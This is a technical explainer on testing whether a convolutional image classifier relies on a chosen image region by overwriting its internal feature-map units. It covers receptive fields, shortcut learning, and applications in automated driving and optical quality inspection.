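# Testing whether an image classifier relies on a region by altering its internal units, in automated driving and optical quality control

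## What the test does and the parts of a network it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. In a car the classes might be "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road", and on a production line "OK" and "not OK". Many classifiers in both fields are convolutional neural networks. Engineers train such a network on labelled example images instead of writing rules for it, so nobody specifies which part of an image the label should depend on. The network can end up giving the right label based on the wrong part of the image, such as "pedestrian" because of the pavement or "not OK" because of the holder that the part sits in.

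One way to test whether a classifier relies on a region of an image is to overwrite the network's internal values for that region partway through its calculation. The tester then lets the network finish and checks whether the class has changed. If the output is still "pedestrian" after the tester has overwritten all the values at the pedestrian's position, the tester has reason to suspect that the label depends on something else.

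### From image to feature map

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid, each a block of weights learned in training. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. Rectification then turns any negative total into zero. Some layers then apply pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer repeats the process on the previous layer's output with its own filters.

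Because each layer builds on the one before, later filters respond to more complex patterns. In their 2013 paper *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer of their network responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fifth to entire objects such as keyboards and dogs.

A convolutional layer outputs a feature map, a grid with several numbers at each position. Each position (a row and a column) is a cell. The output of one filter across all cells is a channel. A unit is one channel at one cell, and its value for a particular image, a single number, is its activation. Many of the original papers, however, use "unit" to mean a whole channel.

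### The example network

A shortened version of VGG-16 is a convenient example because its layout is regular and researchers have studied it closely. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the full network. The full network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. Every filter covers 3 by 3 positions and moves one position at a time, with padding at the border, so the convolutions don't change the size of the grid. Pooling over 2 by 2 positions between blocks halves the grid's height and width.

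| Block | Convolutional layers | Grid | Channels | Distance between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 1 pixel |
| 2 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 2 pixels |
| 3 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 pixels |
| 4 | 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 pixels |
| 5 | 3 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 16 pixels |

The example test uses the last of these layers, conv5_3 (block five, layer three). Its feature map has 14 × 14 = 196 cells and 512 channels, which makes 100,352 units. Neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart in the image, but the area that can affect a unit, its receptive field, is far larger than a 16-pixel square and overlaps with those of its neighbours, which makes it harder to choose a region.

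Everything after the altered layer is the head: the part that turns the feature map into one score per class. In the original VGG-16 the head consists of a fifth pooling step and three fully connected layers. The example network has a simpler one. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the 196 cells, leaving 512 numbers, and one linear layer weights and adds these numbers separately for each class. With $a(i,j,k)$ for the activation at row $i$, column $j$ and channel $k$, the score of class $c$ is

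$$s_c = \beta_c + \sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i,j} a(i,j,k)$$

where the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $\beta_c$ come from training.

A head this simple reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed the layers after conv5_3 from a VGG network and added a head of this kind, with one additional 1,024-channel convolutional layer that is not in the example. The correct class was missing from the five highest-scoring classes for 12.2% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 11.4% for the original network.

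The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second-highest. If the network scores "pedestrian" at 9.1, "cyclist" at 6.4 and every other class lower, it predicts "pedestrian" with a margin of 2.7.

### The test itself

The tester first runs the network on the image and stores the feature map, the predicted class and the margin. The next step is to choose a set of cells $R$, a set of channels $K$ and a replacement value $b(i,j,k)$ for every unit that belongs to both. The altered feature map is

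$$a'(i,j,k) = \begin{cases} b(i,j,k) & \text{if } (i,j)\in R \text{ and } k\in K\\ a(i,j,k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tester then runs the head again on $a'$, with the weights unchanged, and compares the new class and margin with the old ones. The layers before the alteration need to run only once per image, so trying many alterations takes little compute.

For the comparison, the margin after the alteration still refers to the class that the network originally predicted:

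$$m' = s'_c - \max_{d\neq c} s'_d$$

In the invented example, an alteration might lower the "pedestrian" score to 8.0 and raise the "cyclist" score to 6.5. The label stays the same, but the margin drops from 2.7 to 1.5, so the altered units contributed to the margin. If the scores were instead 5.9 and 6.6, the margin would be −0.7 and the predicted class would change to "cyclist", a change called a flip.

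The test has two forms, which differ in which cells $R$ contains. In the removal test, $R$ is the region of interest, the part of the image whose influence is in question. In the keep-only test, $R$ is everything except the region of interest. If a pedestrian takes up 4 by 7 cells and $K$ contains all 512 channels, the removal test overwrites 14,336 units and leaves 86,016 unchanged, and the keep-only test does the reverse.

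The removal and keep-only forms of the test can give different results for the same image. Removal shows whether the region is necessary for the decision, and keep-only shows whether it is sufficient. If the person and the pavement are each enough for the network to output "pedestrian", overwriting the person doesn't change the decision, even though the network does use the person. A keep-only test on the same region would show this use.

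### How it differs from heatmaps, pixel covering and channel ablation

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each part counts towards a class. In class activation mapping, the method of Zhou and colleagues, each cell's value is the sum of its activations, weighted by the linear layer's weights $w_{c,k}$. Making the map takes one run of the network and alters none of its units. The map ranks regions and, with a head as simple as the example's, is closely related mathematically to the removal test. But the ranking alone does not show whether removing a region would change the class. The highest-ranked region may be redundant because another region supports the same label. It may also raise the strongest rival's score by just as much, so that it adds nothing to the margin, and a map for one class does not show this.

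Some heatmaps are made by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) puts these methods in a separate category. Its main example is pixel covering, or occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used to find out whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. The probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square hid the object.

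Covering the region's pixels with a grey square is the most obvious alternative to the test, because it needs no access to the inside of the network. However, the square adds new visual content to the image. Every layer processes it, including its edges, and its effects spread to every cell whose receptive field touches it. Overwriting a feature map changes only the chosen units at that layer, but the cells outside $R$ were computed from the original image and may still carry information about what was in the region. The two methods can therefore give different results even when both work correctly.

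Channel ablation switches off a channel over the whole image. In the notation of the test, $R$ contains all 196 cells, $K$ contains a few channels, and every replacement value is zero. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, at conv5_3 of a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching them off reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but reduced accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and switching off the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

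These results are good evidence that a class can depend on a small group of channels. They show what feature the network responds to, but not where that feature is in the image. Switching off a snow channel removes its response to the snow on both the slope and the roofs. To separate the two, the tester has to alter the channel only in certain cells.

### Origins

Pixel covering dates from 2013 and class activation mapping from 2015. Overwriting part of a feature map came a few years later, at first in networks that generate images. *GAN Dissection* (2018) describes setting chosen channels at chosen locations to zero or to a constant. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues applied a similar operation to classifiers. They split the network into a feature extractor and a decision network, which correspond to the layers before the alteration and the head. They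 then replaced cells from a photograph of one bird species with cells from a photograph of another until the predicted species changed. Their equation is nearly the one above, except that it always replaces all channels of a cell and allows the new values to come from a different position. Their goal was to find the smallest set of cells that changes the prediction, as in the later *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), whereas the tester here chooses the region beforehand and checks whether it matters.

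An experiment in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) comes closer to that purpose. It tested a skin-lesion classifier that used the sticking plasters visible in some photographs. In 25 images with plasters, the researchers gradually replaced the activations inside a mask over the plaster with average activations from an image of bare skin, and tracked the effect on the prediction.

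Two Bosch patent filings from 2020 connect these ideas with driving and inspection. Bosch's *Method of identifying filters in a neural network*, filed in Europe that February, describes how to find the filters whose combined output best matches the part of the image that a person has marked as relevant. The second, filed in December, covers using values from images of other classes to overwrite the positions in a feature map that a binary mask selects (European Patent Office, *Determination of Image Sections Relevant for an Image Classifier*, 2022). Its Chinese grant, *Determining image shares related to image classifier decisions* (Munoz Delgado, 2026), claims the method's use on images of mass-produced products and of traffic. A patent does not establish how well a method works, and there are no published trials of the full procedure on a vehicle or a production line.

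### What the tester has to choose

The result depends on four choices that the formula leaves open. The first is which region of the image to test and which cells correspond to it.

The test also requires choosing a layer. In *Inference Dynamics*, a preprint, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced the cells belonging to a visual cue with cells from a version of the same image without the cue, at one layer after another. In a ResNet-50, another convolutional network, the replacement typically lost most of its effect at 61% of the network's depth on one dataset and 66% on another, because the cue's influence had spread beyond its original position. The example layer, conv5_3, is deeper than that, since it is the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Wang and Lu did not test VGG-16, but their result is a reason not to treat the absence of a flip at conv5_3 as proof that a region is irrelevant.

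The tester also has to choose which units to alter, which may be all 512 channels in the region or only those that respond to a particular feature. Each of these units then needs a replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but it can produce a feature map unlike any from a real image, and the classification may then flip because the values are unusual rather than because the region is gone. Values from a contrast image (a real image of another class) avoid some of this problem but add evidence for that class.

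## Why a correct label is not enough in driving and inspection

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. They keep the test images out of training, but these images normally come from the same source as the training images, such as the same recording drives or weeks of production. A coincidence in the training data is therefore likely to be in the test data too.

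Instead of the object, a network can learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Suppose, as an invented example, that a carmaker records half its images in cities and half on motorways. A pavement appears in 97% of the images with a pedestrian and 3% of those without. A network that detects only pavements is then 97% accurate on both the training set and the test set.

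The shortcut fails on country roads without pavements, where the same network outputs "no pedestrian" for every image. If 5% of those images contain a pedestrian, the network misses every pedestrian but is still 95% accurate.

The most direct check is to collect images in which the coincidence is absent, such as pedestrians on roads without pavements. Engineers should do this where they can, but they first have to guess what the shortcut is, and the images they need are often rare. Alternatively, they can find out which region of the image the classifier relies on, which can expose the dependence on pavements using images the carmaker already has.

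Shortcuts of this kind are common. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes reliance on the background as the best documented shortcut in natural images. It cites earlier work in which classifiers still labelled some photographs correctly after researchers had removed the object. It also cites a comparison of eight agricultural datasets, in six of which patches of mostly background were enough for better-than-chance classification. These results show that backgrounds carry information about the label, but not whether a particular network uses it.

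### Evidence from street scenes

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, studied this question at Bosch's AI research centre. Their networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image. The method keeps the pixels of one object and paints everything else a constant colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings it must restore for the network to label the object as confidently as before.

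Let $x$ be the original image, $O$ the mask of the object, and $M$ a mask with values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the surroundings to restore. If $x_M$ is the resulting image and $f_c$ the network's score for class $c$ at each pixel, the method looks for

$$M^* = \arg\min_M\; \lambda \lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert O\circ\max(f_c(x)-f_c(x_M),\,0)\rVert_1}{\lVert O\rVert_1}$$

The first term penalises the restored area, the second penalises any loss of score inside the object, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An empty $M^*$ means the object alone is enough. In effect, the method runs a keep-only test on pixels and then searches for what is missing.

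Hoyer and colleagues first tested their method on images into which they had introduced a coincidence, so they knew which part of the background it should identify. They placed handwritten digits on two background textures, one in the upper half of the image and one in the lower, and tied one texture to one digit. The trained network segmented that digit markedly worse on images without the coincidence. Their method put more than 90% of the importance it assigned to the background in the correct half. Three methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, put about 50% there, no better than guessing.

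They then used 500 images from Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street scenes. For each object, they calculated how the importance of its surroundings was divided among classes such as road, building and bicycle.

| True class | Network's label | Share of importance on bicycles | Share on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
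| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

Bicycles matter much more when the network outputs "rider", whether or not that label is correct. This fits the idea that a nearby bicycle can make the network mislabel a pedestrian as a "rider", but the results are averages over different people in different scenes, so they do not establish what caused each error. A single photograph from another dataset is more direct evidence. The network labelled a cow standing on a road as a horse, and removing the surroundings changed the label to "cow".

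A second German group looked for shortcuts in a network whose internal values they treated as inaccessible. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi, to sort images into "car" and "no-car". The task was deliberately simple, and the network was 97.48% accurate on the test set. The researchers then trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same task. A BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, here 17 by 17 pixels, so each patch's contribution is easy to see.

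From the BagNet they took patches that were in the top 1% for "car" evidence but contained no car, including examples showing rubbish bins and a kerb. They copied each patch to 198 positions in its source image, one at a time, and ran the original network on the results. The network mislabelled 10% of the "no-car" images in this set as "car" before the copying and 20% afterwards.

Pasting in a patch also creates artificial edges, so the researchers ran controls. On average, a suspected shortcut changed the label to "car" at 20.59 of the 198 positions, and a randomly chosen car-free patch did so at 11.86. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of the suspected shortcuts or replaced them with their average colour, the average fell to between 5 and 8 positions. The content of the patches therefore matters, but more than half of the effect also occurs with random patches. The patches produced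 false "car" labels but barely affected images that contained cars, so the experiment provides no evidence that shortcuts made this network miss cars.

Both experiments are several years old, but more recent work suggests that detectors, which locate each object as well as naming it, still depend on context. *ContextShift* (2026) replaces the backgrounds of photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and grades each new background by how much more often than chance it occurs with the object. Detectors missed objects in the altered scenes mainly because they formed fewer candidate detections, rather than because they gave the candidates low confidence. If that is right, lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of the missed objects.

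Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (University of Oldenburg, 2025), describes how a driving system fails when an unfamiliar condition triggers a hidden weakness in a trained network and causes it to make an error. In one example, adding random black and white pixels to a street image made a modern detector miss the pedestrian directly in front of the car. This is a lack of robustness and not necessarily a shortcut, but good test results had hidden it, just as they can hide a shortcut.

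Feifel also collects published results for 11 detectors on CityPersons, a standard pedestrian dataset. Even for people taller than 50 pixels and no more than 35% hidden, the detectors' average miss rates range from 8.7% to 12.0%. Each average covers detector settings that produce between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. The averages give every such pedestrian equal weight, although a person crossing in front of the car matters more than one sitting on a distant bench.

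Feifel's remedy is a detector that has to recognise body parts, so that an engineer can see whether a detection relies on a head, an arm or a leg. Overwriting internal units instead tests a network already trained without such constraints.

### When context is legitimate evidence

A classifier is sometimes right to use the surroundings. The bicycle in the Cityscapes results is part of what makes a person a rider, because someone who gets off and walks becomes a pedestrian. A useful check is whether the label would still be correct if the context changed. A pedestrian on a road without a pavement is still a pedestrian, so the pavement is not part of the label's meaning.

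Context can also help with an unclear image, such as a distant figure a few pixels high. If appearance and surroundings provide independent evidence, the odds that a pedestrian is present are

$$\text{odds} = \text{odds from the context} \times \text{strength of the evidence from appearance}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of a pedestrian being present, judged from the context alone, are 1 to 10 beside a pavement and 1 to 10,000 on a motorway. Suppose also that a certain shape is 1,000 times as likely to appear if a person is there as if no one is. When the shape appears, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian beside the pavement and 10 to 1 against on the motorway. Given these figures, both conclusions are correct as statements of probability.

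Missing a person on a motorway may nevertheless be fatal, and the training data contain so few people on motorways that the network has had little chance to learn the correct odds of seeing one there. Using context to settle an unclear case is acceptable, but relying on it becomes dangerous when unusual surroundings outweigh a clearly visible person, or when the pavement alone is enough for the network to assign the label "pedestrian".

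### Escapes and false rejects

In a factory, the equivalent of a missed pedestrian is an escape, which is a defective part that the inspection system passes. A false reject is a good part that the system rejects. A single accuracy figure counts both kinds of error together.

Kim, Frommknecht, Bieberstein and colleagues (2023) describe a system that inspects finished components for the German company Witzenmann. A robot places each part under a camera, a convolutional network classifies the image, and the system sorts the part into a bin. The best networks reached 98.7% accuracy on the test data. At that rate, a network would mislabel 130 of every 10,000 parts. These errors could be any mix of false rejects, which are good parts that the company has to re-inspect or scrap, and escapes, which are defective parts that go to customers.

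Whether 98.7% is a good result also depends on how many parts are defective. If 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, a system that passes every part is 99% accurate. Nor can we tell from the 98.7% figure which part of the image determined the label. Kim and colleagues also applied an explanation method to their network, evidently because they saw a need for this information.

Schwebig and Tutsch (2020) report the two errors separately in *Compilation of training datasets for use of convolutional neural networks*. They trained a network to sort images of solder joints from Bosch's electronics production into one class for good joints and four for different defects. When they trained it on 62,500 images of one small type of capacitor, it correctly labelled 97.4% of 1,000 test images of that type. Escapes made up 0.1% of the test images and false rejects 0.4%. In the remaining errors, the network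 confused one defect with another.

These percentages look small partly because the test set has 200 images of each class, so only 200 of its 1,000 images show good parts. The 0.4% of images that are false rejects amount to four images, or 2% of the good parts. On a line where almost every part is good, a 2% rate would give about 200 false rejects in 10,000 parts. The escape figure is based on a single image, far too few for a reliable estimate.

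More defective parts would help, but a well-run factory produces few of them. Schwebig and Tutsch tried to make up for the shortage by rotating, shifting and filtering existing images, and by adding simulated ones. Neither approach improved overall performance on the capacitor that the network had been trained to inspect. Schwebig and Tutsch suggest that altered copies add images but no information. A rare defect may therefore have so few test images that a network could miss them all with little effect on its accuracy.

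A region test should help to explain one of the escapes that Schwebig and Tutsch describe. The capacitor was in the right place, but the solder joint on its left side was too weak. The network classified the part as good, which they attribute to the dominant features of a good part elsewhere in the image. A tester could make the left joint the region of interest and check whether it influenced the decision.

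### Shortcuts on a production line

The shortage of defective parts can create shortcuts. Suppose a factory photographs good parts on the line but collects the defective ones and photographs them later at a repair bench. The bench has a different holder and a different lamp, so the network can separate the classes without examining the parts. If most of the defective parts come from one bad batch, the network could use the batch mark in the same way. Both cases are hypothetical, but something similar has happened in medical imaging.

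Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined chest X-rays from two collections, and all the COVID-19 cases came from the smaller one. Their classifier was 88.6% accurate with both classes weighted equally, but within the smaller collection it labelled 40% of the images without COVID-19 as positive. It relied on a model that someone else had already trained, which treated COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on them.

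The solder-joint results contain a likely shortcut from a real production line. The network often classified larger components as foreign objects, whatever their condition, apparently because it had learned to associate size with that defect. Schwebig and Tutsch point out that in some training images a larger component lay on top of the small capacitor by mistake, and that "foreign object" was the correct label for these images. The network's accuracy on the next larger capacitor was only 75.7%, but it rose to 95.7% when the training data included larger capacitors.

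The network also performed poorly on images from another inspection machine by the same manufacturer, which Schwebig and Tutsch attribute to differences in lighting and camera noise. Adding images from a second manufacturer's machine to the training data largely solved the problem for that machine. This is good evidence that a network can depend on the conditions at one inspection station, but it does not show that a particular region of the image caused the errors.

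Some inspection systems learn only from good parts, so they need no defective examples. They reject a part if its image differs too much from those of good parts, an approach known as anomaly detection. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every model it examined was right for the wrong reason in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues later measured the harm this can do. The figures here come from their 2024 preprint, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

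One study used five product categories from MVTec AD, a public set of inspection images, to test a simple model that compares images pixel by pixel. The model scored 0.92 on F1, which combines the share of rejected parts that are defective with the share of defective parts that the model catches. An explanation method showed that the model relied mostly on the defects, but also on fine-grained detail in the background.

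The researchers then simulated a minor software update by changing how the system shrinks each image. The new method smooths the image and improves its quality but removes fine detail. The system's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defective parts it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated method that uses features from a convolutional network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred the images before passing them to the models, the change had almost no effect on either model.

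Testing by region is limited in this case because fine detail is spread over the whole image, so overwriting one region removes only part of the shortcut. A region test is better suited to a cue with a definite position, such as a holder, a printed mark or a reflection.

Altering whole channels can help when a cue appears in varying places. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used image model, partly recognised garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner of the photograph. When they added the logo to every truck image, accuracy at distinguishing eight types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the images with the logo returned to 85.0%. The result supports the idea that a shortcut can depend on identifiable internal units, at least when the cue is as distinctive as text.

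### How the harms compare

The same kind of shortcut has different consequences on a road and in a factory.

| | Automated driving | Optical quality control |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of one error | A missed pedestrian may die; a false alarm may cause sudden braking | An escape costs anything from a complaint to a life; a false reject costs a part or a second inspection |
| Number of decisions | Many images per second, from every vehicle in a fleet | Usually one or a few images per part |
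| Control over the scene | Almost none | Considerable: the factory chooses the camera, lamp and holder |
| Second look | Later images and other sensors, with very little time | Repeat or manual inspection, if the system flags the part |

The difference in severity depends on the product. Schwebig and Tutsch note that a fault in automotive electronics can cause deaths, so a fault that inspection misses can lead to a road accident. For cosmetic scratches, rejecting good parts may well cost more than letting scratched ones through.

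Rare errors become frequent when a classifier makes many decisions. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 11 wrong labels an hour. Many of these would be harmless if isolated, because the next image would correct them. But errors from a shortcut tend to come in runs. If a network needs a pavement to recognise a pedestrian, it will miss the person in every image until the surroundings change.

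Controlling the scene helps the factory, but it can also hide a shortcut for longer. The holder and lamp may stay the same for years, and the network's accuracy remains high until the factory replaces them. Every part inspected after that is affected. On the road, the surroundings change constantly, so failures are more likely to appear early, but they are scattered over many places and harder to trace to a common cause.

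A second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first check's. If two checks each miss 1% of cases independently, both miss the same case only once in 10,000. If the same shortcut causes both to fail, the combined miss rate stays at 1%. A radar or lidar sensor does not depend on the camera image, but the same network may repeat its error on a second camera image. In a factory, a person can re-inspect rejected parts, but a missed defect gets no second check unless the factory also re-inspects parts that pass. Schwebig and Tutsch intended their network as a second check on an existing inspection system, although it evaluates the images the first system took, so a shadow across a solder joint can cause errors in both.

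## Choosing the region and the layer

A region of interest is defined in pixels, but the test alters cells. The tester has to decide which pixels belong to the region, find the corresponding cells, and pick a layer where those cells still mainly describe the region. A mistake in any of these steps can cause a flip unrelated to the region or hide a related one.

### Where the region comes from

On a production line, an inspector usually marks the region by drawing an outline around a defect. A scratch has a clear edge, but a shallow dent is visible mainly through the shading around it, so the outline should include the shading. In driving data, annotators more often draw a box around each object. Boxes are quick to draw, but a box around a walking person also contains some of the road behind them. A segmentation mask follows the person's outline more closely. If another network produces the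 mask, its errors may coincide with the classifier's, especially if both were trained on the same images.

A second sensor or imaging method gives a more independent way to locate the region. Lidar can locate a pedestrian, and a height scan can show where a dent begins and ends. The tester must align the two images carefully, because an error of 16 pixels moves the region by a whole cell in the example network. Composite images avoid this uncertainty because whoever makes them decides where each part goes. Wang and Lu used such composites, including birds on land or water backgrounds.

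A Bosch patent, *Plausibility check of the output of neural classifier networks* (Groh, 2023), derives the area that should matter from known features of the image. Engineers start with a description of a feature's type, its position or how pronounced it is, which they can obtain by generating the image or by using a sensor other than the camera. They derive an expected relevance map from this description, make a heatmap of the network's actual decision, and score how well the two agree.

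In the patent's main claim, the expected map for one image is the heatmap of another, adjusted for what has changed between them. Groh gives the example of an oncoming car in two successive images. The first heatmap highlights the car and the road edges. In the second image the car is closer, so its highlighted area should be larger and in a new position, while the road edges should stay the same.

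This checks only consistency, and a consistent heatmap can still be wrong. If the first heatmap highlights the car's shadow instead of the car, the second may match the expected map perfectly, because the shadow moves with the car. A poor match is ambiguous too, since either the heatmap method or the classifier may be at fault. In the patent, the score serves mainly to choose between heatmap methods, and it can be used to reject any method that does worse than a trivial map, such as random values. For a region test, the feature's known position is the useful part, because the tester can convert it directly into a region of interest without making a heatmap.

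The tester should fix the region before seeing any results, regardless of how the region was chosen. Suppose that altering an irrelevant region flips the class 5% of the time because the alteration disturbs the network. A tester who tries 20 such regions, with independent results, has a 64% chance of at least one flip and could then report that region as important. Taking the region from the network's own heatmap has a similar drawback, because the test then measures whether the network uses whatever the heatmap highlighted, which may not be the defect. Searching for influential regions is a reasonable way to discover unknown shortcuts, but the tester should then confirm the finding on new images.

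### From pixels to cells

At conv5_3, neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart, so the simplest mapping divides the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, one for each cell. A region of 64 by 64 pixels aligned with the tiles covers 4 by 4 cells, or 16 of the 196. Counting both from zero, pixel rows 80 to 143 correspond to cell rows 5 to 8.

The mapping is right only if each tile lies at the centre of the area that affects its cell. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for this centre from the width, padding and step of every layer. For cell $u$ at conv5_3, the formula gives pixel $16u + 7.5$, the middle of the tile. In networks such as the standard ResNet-50, where every filter and pooling window has an odd width $k$ and padding of $(k-1)/2$, the centres fall at pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on. These pixels are at the edges of the tiles, so simple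 tiling would misplace a region by half a cell.

Few real regions line up with the tiles. If the 64-pixel region starts at pixel 88 in both directions, it fills three tiles in each direction and half of another at each end. Including every tile it touches gives 25 cells, while including only the tiles it fills gives 9. For a removal test, the larger set is usually safer because leftover parts of the object could preserve the label, but it also removes more of the surroundings. Running the test with both sets shows whether the choice affects the result.

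The tester must also apply the same cropping and shrinking to the region as to the image. If the system shrinks a camera image from 2,240 pixels across to 224, a scratch 30 pixels wide becomes 3 pixels wide. A defect of 3 by 3 pixels fills only 3.5% of a tile, so overwriting its cell removes far more than the defect. A flip would then show only that something in that area matters. It can help to use an earlier layer with a finer grid or a classifier trained on enlarged sections of the part. Enlarging the image only for the test is risky, because the network may never have processed parts at that scale.

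Cells near the border behave differently because part of the area they draw on is padding, the zeros that the network adds around the image. For a cell in the top row of conv5_3, 90 of the 196 pixel rows in its receptive field are padding. Only the four cells in the middle of the grid have receptive fields entirely inside the image. A control region should therefore be about as far from the border as the region of interest.

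### How much of the image affects a cell

The receptive field is much larger than the tile because it grows with every layer. If a layer has filters of width $k$, and neighbouring positions in its input are $j$ pixels apart, then

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j$$

where $r$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels. For a single pixel of the image, both $r$ and $j$ equal 1. Each convolution in VGG-16 has $k = 3$ and adds $2j$. Each pooling step has $k = 2$, so it adds $j$ and then doubles the pixel step for the layers that follow.

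| Block | Pixel step $j$ | Width after the block's convolutions | Width after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 + 3 × 8 = 40 | 44 |
| 4 | 8 | 44 + 3 × 16 = 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 100 + 3 × 32 = 196 | (not used) |

One cell at conv5_3 can therefore depend on an area 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. *TraceNet* (2024) defines the receptive field of a group of units as the union of their separate fields. The fields of four neighbouring cells in a row span 196 + 3 × 16 = 244 pixels, which is wider than the image, so a block of 4 by 4 cells in the middle of the grid can depend on every pixel.

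In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) permanently disconnected the lower 9 of the 14 rows of cells in a modified VGG-16 from the rest of the network. The remaining five rows draw on the top 170 pixel rows of the image, although their tiles cover only the top 80. Only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, therefore had no effect on the output. The network still had the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

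Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made heatmaps for images with an animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom 54 rows. Seven of the eight heatmap methods assigned importance to the bottom part, although it could not affect the output. For Grad-CAM, a widely used successor to class activation mapping, the map's strength in that part averaged 23% of its total strength on one set of images and 22% on another. This happens because these methods give each channel a single weight for the whole image, whereas this network's head treats the rows differently. The example network averages over all cells, so this particular error cannot arise there.

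The eighth method, HiResCAM, gave the bottom part no importance. But it left 61% of the image blank, including many pixel rows that affected the output. It correctly identified which cells the head used, but not which pixels had influenced those cells. A region test that relies on tiles can go wrong in the same way.

### Two errors from overlapping receptive fields

Suppose the pedestrian occupies the 64 by 64 pixels in the example and the tester overwrites the corresponding 16 cells. These cells also contain information about the pavement. If the label changes because that information was lost, the tester may wrongly conclude that the network relies on the pedestrian.

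The tester may also make the opposite error and wrongly conclude that the pedestrian is irrelevant. All 180 cells outside the region have receptive fields that include some of the pedestrian's pixels, and even a cell in the corner of the grid can draw on a 26-by-26-pixel patch of the pedestrian. If the label stays the same, the head may still be using information about the pedestrian from these unaltered cells.

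A keep-only test has the same weakness. The cells it preserves may carry enough information about the pavement to support the label "pedestrian", so the person appears sufficient when the classifier is actually relying on the pavement. The errors can occur together and won't necessarily cancel out.

The usual reply is that the receptive field exaggerates the problem, because most of its pixels have hardly any influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence is typically concentrated around the centre and falls off in a bell shape, because a central pixel can affect the unit through many more routes in the network than a pixel at the edge. They call the area with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a stack of similar layers, its width grows with the square root of the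 number of layers, while the full receptive field's width grows linearly. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses "effective receptive field" for the full area that could influence a unit.

To measure the effective field, Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the central unit of a layer and to 0 at all others, then propagated it back to the image. The result shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change that unit. They averaged these results over repeated runs. In tests on artificial networks, they counted a pixel as part of the field if its value exceeded about 4.6% of the value at the centre. In a residual network for street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 after.

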